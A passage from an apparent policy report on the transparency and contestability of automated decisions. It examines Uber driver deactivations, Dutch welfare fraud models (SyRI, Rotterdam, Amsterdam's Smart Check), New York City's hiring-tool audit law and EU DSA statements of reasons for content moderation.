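The groups still see only what Uber releases. They can show that many drivers lost their accounts without hearing from anyone, but they need a regulator or a court to inspect the fraud rules and the risk team's files. Busuioc and colleagues' description of such groups as "fire alarms" fits the French case well, although the authority didn't impose its fine until six years after the CNIL received the complaint.

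### What an explanation could have achieved

Suppose Uber's software blocks a driver on a Friday evening for taking a long detour, which he took because the police had closed a bridge. A full explanation would name the trip, the rule and the weight of each factor, and he could answer it with a news report about the closure. But if no employee has the authority to lift the block, he still loses the weekend's income. The explanation may also come too late, since the GDPR generally gives companies a month to answer a request for access. By then a brief block is over, and he can use the explanation only to seek compensation or prevent another block.

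Drivers with low ratings would gain even less from an explanation. Once Uber has permanently closed a driver's account, he can't improve his rating because he no longer has passengers to rate him. He therefore has no recourse through the app, whereas a refused loan applicant may have some. Even a complete and truthful explanation of why he lost his work wouldn't give him a way to get it back.

He could still take the explanation to someone outside the company. In a separate case in April 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers who had received no further explanation for their dismissal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The 2023 ruling entitled drivers to information, which might help them win such an order but doesn't itself restore their accounts. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class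 action to seek compensation for drivers, which the 2026 fine doesn't provide.

An employee who can lift any block but sees only the words "suspected fraud" has little reason to overrule the software. The driver can't help unless he knows which trip is in question, but he can mention the closed bridge without seeing the software's weights or full list of rules. A message identifying the trip, and an employee who could read his reply that evening and restore his account, would have helped him more than a complete description of the software with nobody to act on it.

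## Dutch welfare fraud models opened to outside reviewers

Uber's drivers and their supporters never got to examine the software that had blocked them, but the Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam let journalists study the models they had built to decide whose welfare benefits or applications to investigate. A few years earlier, the Dutch government had refused to show a similar system even to a court.

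### SyRI, a system the court could not check

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked files from Dutch tax, benefits and other public agencies to find people who might be committing fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property and housing. The risk model gave people points for each suspicious indicator, with more points for rarer ones. If someone scored above a cut-off, officials could file a "risk report" marking that person as worth investigating.

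A coalition of civil society groups sued the government, which they suspected of using data mining and deep learning. The government said it used a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records. The Hague District Court found in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it could not check this description, because the government had disclosed neither the model nor its indicators. The government said it withheld them because people who knew them could adjust their behavior.

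The people affected knew even less than the judges. The government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette, but it had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them. Officials could keep a report for two years. People could ask whether the register of reports included them, but they would first have to suspect that it did. The court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a report.

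The court accepted that fighting fraud could justify some intrusion into private life, but it ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem neighborhoods, and the judges saw a risk that the model would treat poverty or a migration background as a sign of fraud. They could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk.

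The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The court declined to order disclosure of the model, so the claimants won without seeing it. The ruling also left room for a government to keep such a model secret if other legal safeguards make up for the secrecy.

### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Since 2017, Rotterdam had been using its own model, built with the consultancy Accenture. It gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients each year. Some had to send in documents, and others got home visits from investigators who reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could cost people part or all of their benefits.

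Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. In March 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, and the magazine *Wired* published an investigation of it. Lighthouse Reports had made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to grant this level of access (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

*Suspicion Machines Methodology* describes how Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the material over nearly two years. The city first sent the code it had used to train the model, a list of the 315 variables and their importance, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. Later it sent the trained model file, which was the most useful item because the journalists could enter any person's data and get the score the city would have got.

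To test the model realistically, the journalists also needed data on real recipients. For privacy reasons, the city refused to share its training data and instead sent charts summarizing each variable. But the code of the web page that displayed the charts contained the underlying records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided to keep it until after publication. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

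### What the tests found

Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used the answers to up to nine questions about a person to correct errors left by the trees before it. Nobody could work out a score by reading the trees, so Braun and colleagues ran two kinds of test.

The journalists first compared groups as they appeared in the data, counting how many people from each had scores in the top 10 percent. Parents, for example, were 1.7 times as common there as in the data as a whole. For the second test, the journalists made two copies of the data and changed only one characteristic, so that one copy contained only parents and the other only people without children. In this test, being a parent of one child made people only 1.09 times as common in the top group. Most of the difference in the first test therefore came from things that tend to accompany parenthood, such as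 having been in a relationship.

| Group | Compared with | Times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People with poor Dutch | People with good Dutch | 2.22 |
| Women | Men | 1.25 |
| People with money problems | People without them | More than 2 |
| A migrant mother | A single Dutch man | More than 5 |

Age had the largest effect on the model's risk scores. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The model learned this pattern from training data that included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

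Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. When the city chose people at random, it found violations in about 21 percent of cases. If the 50 percent improvement applies to that rate, about 32 of every 100 people flagged would have broken a rule, and the other 68 would have faced an investigation despite breaking none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance data, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right, but such a small improvement is a weak justification for searching people's homes.

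The journalists could not establish whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because the city withheld on privacy grounds which people in the data had broken the rules. A fraud model is supposed to give higher scores to groups that commit more fraud, so a higher score for women doesn't by itself prove an error. The case against the language variables is stronger, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination. Rotterdam agreed that these variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It also acknowledged the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

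### What recipients in Rotterdam knew

The people who were scored could see almost none of this. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* reports that they did not know how the city calculated a score. Government-backed auditors found that recipients couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a *Wired* and Lighthouse story republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city paused the model after the auditors reported this and warned of biased results.

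A recipient whom Rotterdam called in for an interview could not know whether a high score was the reason, because the city also picked people at random and through studies of particular themes.

Some recipients might have had good grounds for a challenge. The model used caseworkers' subjective assessments, including comments on people's appearance, which a recipient might have disputed. It also stored each person's language as a number. Many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and they were overrepresented among the high scores. A recipient who saw that entry could have asked the city to replace it with her actual language. The journalists found the problem in the data only after the city had stopped using the model.

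### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city wanted it to replace the caseworkers who decided which new welfare applications to investigate, and to flag fewer applicants while finding more applications with serious errors. A flag led to further checks, and an employee still made the final decision.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions are easier to trace than those of most machine learning systems. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, although it admitted that its staff had been subjective in judging which cases were worth investigating.

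Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Making the model fairer would not have addressed this objection, and the city went ahead with the experiment.

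The city then had to decide what would count as fair. The figures below are for the first version of the model and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
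| Share wrongly flagged among applicants not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in this dataset were worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally can't produce equal results for both on every measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

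To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases where nothing was wrong. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicious applications and features that were common among non-Western applicants.

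| Stage | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, tested without consequences for applicants | Men (14 percent more likely), non-Dutch applicants (30 percent) and non-Western applicants (almost twice as likely) |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Western and non-Western applicants almost equal |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women (22 percent more likely) and Dutch nationals |

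The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications worth investigating. The city could probably have reduced the number of flags by raising the 0.56 threshold. The reversed bias was harder to explain, though some of it could have been chance because the pilot was so small. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but he could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

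Applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about this. The city had measured the caseworkers' bias only as a baseline for the model. It promised a separate report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

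Amsterdam gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust these numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. However, the journalists saw no sign of manipulation, and the totals largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. They also found that applicants who were full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not looked for, and that correcting the model for nationality had widened this gap.

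### The public algorithm register

In spring 2023 Amsterdam added Smart Check to the Algorithm Register, a national website launched in 2022 where Dutch public bodies describe the algorithms they use. An entry typically gives an algorithm's purpose, its data sources, the role of staff, any impact assessments and a contact address.

The register is far from complete. In December 2024 it held 610 algorithms, of which 286 were "impactful", meaning that they directly affect residents. *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), a report by the Dutch transparency group Open State, estimated that these made up less than 2 percent of the impactful algorithms in use or development. That percentage assumes a total of 16,000, a rough guess based on 1,600 public bodies with an average of ten each. The national audit office estimated the share at about 5 percent.

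The Dutch algorithm register had 1,000 entries by September 2025, according to a junior minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The junior minister did not yet want to make registration compulsory and instead asked government auditors to check the entries' quality and completeness. The tax authority had published 35 entries and counted 84 impactful algorithms, according to another letter to the chamber in 2025. The benefits agency SVB had registered all the impactful algorithms it knew of, according to a third letter. In October 2026, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) still described entries as incomplete and called purchased algorithms a blind spot.

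Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness* in its automatic English translation, shows that even a detailed description may do little to help someone challenge a decision. An applicant who read it would learn that the model used her address, housing situation, assets, income and earlier benefits, and that employees checked each flag. The entry doesn't give the threshold or the weight of each feature, and she could not look up her own score. It lists a general email address but no procedure for objecting to a flag.

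The entry is also out of date. The city edited it in September 2025 and marked the algorithm as out of use, but left in its claims that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers did and is better at choosing cases to investigate. The pilot had cast doubt on both claims almost two years earlier. Someone who relied on the register would not learn why the city stopped.

Using an invented name, Open State describes a man who objected to the official valuation of his apartment because similar ones in his building had lower values. The municipality told him it could do nothing. He made some progress after contacting the ombudsman, but the valuation did not change and nobody explained it. He could have learned from a register entry that a statistical model was involved, but he needed to know why the model had treated his apartment differently, and he needed someone with the authority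 to correct the figure.

A register entry is most useful to an affected person who doesn't yet know that an algorithm exists. Once she knows, she can ask the agency for the data it holds about her and check them for errors. Journalists can use the register to decide which agencies to ask for code and test results. The Dutch government is considering stronger transparency duties for individual algorithmic decisions, according to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house. These duties could matter more to a refused applicant than completing the register.

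### Whether disclosure lets people cheat

The government's argument for keeping SyRI secret has some merit. One of the government's examples of a suspicious pattern was a person with several lock-up garages in one neighborhood who registered several vehicles within a short time. Someone hiding assets who knew that rule could put a few of the cars in a relative's name.

Most of the characteristics that mattered in Rotterdam's model are much harder to game. People can't change their age, and few would change their family situation to lower a fraud score. They could learn Dutch, but the city already wants them to do that, so it would have no reason to object. This resembles Rudin's point about gaming credit scores. The older "fraudescorekaart" also relied on characteristics such as gender and parenthood. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk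 Science Underpins Fraud Scores*.

Smart Check is a closer test of gaming because some of its features depended on what applicants reported. An applicant could lower her score by hiding assets, but investigators could ask for bank statements and already look for hidden assets. The published accounts of the pilot do not mention applicants gaming the model, but the pilot ran for only a few months and few applicants are likely to have read the register. Rotterdam provides no evidence either way because the city had stopped using its model before releasing it. The city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

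Fear of cheating is a reason not to publish a model, but it doesn't justify withholding error rates for each group or hiding the model from judges, who could examine it in confidence. The totals that Amsterdam returned to the journalists showed whom the model wrongly flagged, but would do little to help an applicant avoid a flag.

A city can also limit the damage from gaming by continuing to investigate some people at random, as Rotterdam did. A recipient who learned how to keep a low score could still be chosen. If random checks began to find more violations among people with low scores, this would suggest that people were gaming the model or that the model had stopped working for some other reason.

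## New York City's published audits of hiring tools

New York City requires employers to publish figures on how some hiring and promotion software treats different groups. Journalists had to ask Rotterdam and Amsterdam for such figures on their fraud models. Under New York's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, an employer can't use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Researchers who searched for these documents found few, and they couldn't tell how many were missing because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

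### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote its detailed rules. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers software that makes predictions about candidates or sorts them into groups, if a computer worked out at least some of the inputs and their weights. A machine learning model that rates résumés would meet this condition, but a scorecard designed entirely by people would not. The law applies only if the employer also relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence.

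The law applies at every stage of hiring, including the first screening of résumés. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, explains that the law doesn't cover software that looks for people to invite to apply, because they haven't yet applied for a specific job.

An auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, and several employers may use the same audit if each contributes data to it or has never used the tool before.

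The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group and how each group fared. Candidates who live in the city must get ten business days' notice that the employer uses a tool and which characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Candidates can also find out what type of data the tool collects and where the data come from. Unlike the notices that American lenders send, these disclosures don't give a rejected person the reasons for the decision.

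### What an impact ratio shows

The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using this formula:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 men (50 percent) and 60 women (30 percent). The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 can keep using the tool under this law, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

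A woman the tool rejected learns that women did worse as a group. If the tool had advanced women at the same rate as men, 40 of the 140 rejected women would have gone through, but she can't tell whether she would have been one of them. She also can't tell from the ratio why women did worse. The tool may penalize something irrelevant that is more common among women, or a smaller share of the women than of the men who applied may have had a license the job requires.

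She would learn just as little from a good ratio. If the tool had advanced 100 men and 100 women, the ratio would be 1 even if the tool had misread her résumé and overlooked her degree. Unlike Amsterdam's error rates, an impact ratio does not measure whether the selections were correct, so a tool that picked candidates at random would score very well.

When a tool scores candidates without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but the employer may use the scores differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's rate divided by the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, it has selected 16 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women. The ratio at that cut-off is 0.25, but the published audit would still show 1.

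Combining sex and race can reveal gaps that neither shows alone. In DCWP's invented example of a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio is 0.82 for women but 0.33 for Asian women. Ratios for small groups are unreliable, though. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so one more scoring above the median would have raised their ratio to 0.44. Auditors may leave out ratios for groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which are often Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

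### The search for audits and notices

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the required documents. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and also checked its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, but did not apply for any jobs. The researchers then verified the findings and asked the employers for corrections, which turned up two more audits.

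| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without job openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Some of the others may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows but the students could not have seen. The sample also leans toward professional jobs, so the figures may not hold for jobs in shops or warehouses.

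Even students trained for the search often found nothing after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Only 31 percent of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. None of the audits explained its figures well enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues found no audit for 253 of the 267 employers hiring in the city, but they argue that this doesn't show that most employers were breaking the law. Among employers that owed an audit, the share that published one could be anywhere from about 5 percent, if all 253 used a tool that the law covers, to 100 percent, if none did. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer had to publish one.

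Whether the law covers a hiring tool depends on how much weight the employer gives its output. Suppose one employer bases its decisions 40 percent on an AI score, 30 percent on an interview and 30 percent on a work sample. The law applies because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If another employer uses the same software but bases its decisions 40 percent on the score and 60 percent on an interview, the law doesn't apply, because the interview outweighs the score. Candidates can't see these weights, so they can't tell whether the law applies, and they have no formal way under the law to challenge the employer's view of its own process.

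Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and they may have been right. An employer with no published audit may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have correctly decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. But it may also have misread the law, never heard of it, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

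Employers with bad audit results have a reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

The researchers would apply the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer claims to use it. This would remove most of the ambiguity, but employers would have to pay for audits of scores they barely consider. Colorado's new rules take a middle course by presuming that a score influenced the decision but letting the employer prove otherwise.

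### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Auditors in the companion study believed that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Their impressions, though not measurements, fit the suspicion that employers publish mainly the good results.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection, all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. This result conflicts less with the earlier finding than it appears to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. Still, fear of lawsuits doesn't stop every employer from publishing an unfavorable ratio.

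The numbers may be wrong because applicants often don't state their sex or race. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half. For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and also assesses 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 are women and the tool rejects them, it has selected 40 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.67. If it selects them all instead, the ratio rises to 1.

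Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

The law also allows auditors to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16 percent of the audit reports used it. Some auditors generated fake scores with a random number function. These scores are about equal across groups whatever the real tool does, so the audit can't detect bias in the tool. Where employers pooled their data, readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.

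### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site.

The small number of complaints doesn't mean that employers were following the law. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's helpline, about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which candidates who never received a notice are unlikely to know.

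DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They blamed the difference on DCWP's methods, since it had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's count doesn't show how many of these potential violations would have led to fines. But both teams reviewed the same material, so the gap suggests that DCWP missed problems a careful check would have found.

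DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These steps could help with the problem of scope, because an investigator who sees how recruiters use a score can judge how much it counts, which searching more websites would not reveal.

DCWP has become more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reported in November that DCWP had gained money, staff and a research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. A city council bill from May would create an office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The law itself seems to have changed little so far. In August, DCWP's web page on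 the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed only the 2023 rule and guidance, with no amendments or penalties.

### Readers other than candidates

Published audits could be useful even if job seekers never read them. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, would normally see such figures only after someone complained. A company choosing between two hiring tools could compare their impact ratios, which would give a vendor with poor results a commercial reason to improve.

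Despite their criticism of the law, Wright and colleagues think it is most likely to work through the employers that buy the tools. To get an audit, an employer has to record whom its tool selects, discuss what the tool does and consider whether it needs the tool. There is some evidence that the law leads employers to reconsider using these tools. One employer told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had also avoided them, even without enforcement.

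Candidates may or may not benefit when employers give up these tools. The law doesn't require audits of human recruiters, so nobody can compare them with the tools. Human decisions can be biased too, as Amsterdam found with its caseworkers.

The defense is also weaker as long as the audits are hard to compare. Employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and Gerchick and colleagues found a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. They recommend a public repository, a standard format and version numbers for the tools. With these, a buyer could check whether a product had improved, and a regulator could spot a vendor whose tools did badly at many employers.

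Connecticut's law instead requires notices but not audits. It takes effect on 1 October 2027 and draws on New York City's law, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers will have to tell candidates the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the categories and sources of the data it analyzes. Courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers will have a reason to test their tools but not to publish the results. Candidates in Connecticut may therefore learn more about the tool that assessed them than candidates in New York City do, but regulators and buyers will have no published ratios to compare.

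## Statements of reasons for moderation decisions in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms in the European Union to document each post they remove and each account they suspend. They must send the user a "statement of reasons" and submit a copy to a public database. This gives them less discretion than employers in New York, who decide for themselves whether they have to publish an audit. According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 367 platforms submitted about 3.8 billion statements in the 180 days up to early September 2026. The DSA system is probably the largest that gives affected people and outside reviewers a record of the same decision.

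### What a statement contains

Article 17 of the DSA applies when a platform restricts a post, a payment or an account because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, lists what the user must receive:

- the restriction, with its territory and duration where relevant
- the facts behind it, and whether the platform used automated means
- the law or rule the platform relied on, and why the content falls under it
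- how to seek redress

Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organization, argued in a complaint against Facebook that a statement of reasons must clearly identify the content at issue and give users enough facts to exercise their remedies effectively.

Under Article 24(5), the platform also sends the statement to the database, without personal data or the post itself. Suppose a photographer posts an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, which the platform's rules allow, but software removes it. The table shows how the public record of the removal might look, using the main fields in the European Commission's *API and Schema*.

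| Field | Entry | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | Ask the platform to restore the photo |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | Argue about the platform's rules, since proving that the photo is legal would not be enough |
| Rule | Adult nudity policy | Look up the policy and find the exception for blurred images |
| Explanation | "This content violates our nudity policy" | Very little, because it doesn't identify what broke the rule |
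| Facts relied on | "Our systems detected a violation" | Very little, for the same reason |
| Category | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions | Nothing |
| Keyword (optional) | Nudity | Nothing new |
| Content type and dates | Image, posted and removed on 3 March | Work out which photo it was |
| Territory | All EU countries | Object if the rule applies in only some of them |
| Source | Platform's own initiative | Rule out a report by another user |
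| Automation | Automated detection, fully automated decision | Point out that no person has looked at the photo |
| Identifier | A code chosen by the platform | Quote it in a complaint, if the platform gives it to her |

Although this record is poor, the photographer can build a good case because she has the photo. She can quote the exception and point to the blurring. She can't dispute how the software recognized nudity, or show that it left similar photos up, because the record contains nothing about either. Someone who has lost a whole account needs a more detailed statement, since they may not know which posts the platform objected to.

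An outside reviewer who reads the same record can't tell whether the photo broke the rules. In the loan example, a reviewer could at least recalculate the 330 points from the inputs, but here the main input, the photo, is missing. The public copy also has no field for how to challenge the decision, although the user's copy must include this information.

Real statements often explain just as little. Brandes took 25 from the database, each from a different platform, graded them with a language model and then checked the grades. In 18, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading this was true of 24. One platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A platform can evidently fill in every mandatory field without giving a reason, though the proportions may not hold for the whole database because the sample is tiny and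 nearly all of it comes from one day.

### Vague grounds

In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of 131 million statements of reasons from November 2023, put the share above 99.8 percent. Relying on platforms' terms weakens a user's position because platforms can prohibit lawful content.

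Platforms must also choose a category for each decision, and the most common choice is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) argues that the form is partly to blame. Any post that breaks a specific rule also violates the platform's terms, so the catch-all category is always accurate. The category also has optional keywords for specific types of content, including nudity and adult sexual material.

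Ranucci and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to sort passages from 447 policy documents, covering 31 services, into the same categories. It chose the catch-all most often, in 21.4 percent of its assignments, although it faced no legal risk. Its labels often differed from those of the person who checked a sample, especially for the catch-all, so the overlap in the form itself is better evidence.

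### Automation and missing decisions

Software alone made 43 percent of the decisions recorded in the DSA Transparency Database in the 180 days to September 2026. This figure is a poor measure of automation on social media, because online shopping dominates the database. Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, an independent site that compiles the data.

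*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyzes all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted for July to December 2025. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, though their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked practically all of its decisions as involving no automation but recorded making them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible.

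The same platforms publish regular transparency reports, whose totals should match the database. Since July 2025 the reports have had to use a common format, so Trujillo and colleagues could compare the two sources by computer. The table covers actions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
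| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

X submits statements only about illegal content, so its enforcement of its own rules doesn't appear in the database. In other cases, the database records more actions than the platform's report. Snapchat's database entries include about 1.76 million actions that followed notices of illegal content, but its report lists fewer than 3,000. The researchers can't tell which source is right or why the two differ, and they would miss any action that a platform left out of both.

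The DSA requires platforms to submit statements of reasons "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

Outsiders could find these problems only because each platform had to report the same activity twice. But the platform writes both reports, and even signed records, covered in the next section, would not prove that the original entries were true.

### Complaints to the platform

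Article 20 of the DSA lets users complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. The Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million decisions through these internal systems and that platforms had reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. New York's hiring law drew hardly any complaints. The difference may be due in part to the DSA's requirement that platforms tell users about each decision and how to challenge it.

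The 30 percent reversal rate covers only appealed decisions, since nobody re-examines the ones that users accept. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions. It also doesn't show that the stated reasons helped, since the photographer could complain as soon as she noticed that her photo was gone. The experiments on people's wish to appeal can't show this either, because they didn't measure whose appeals succeeded.

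### Independent dispute bodies

Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine of these bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Users generally pay nothing, because platforms cover the costs. The bodies' decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

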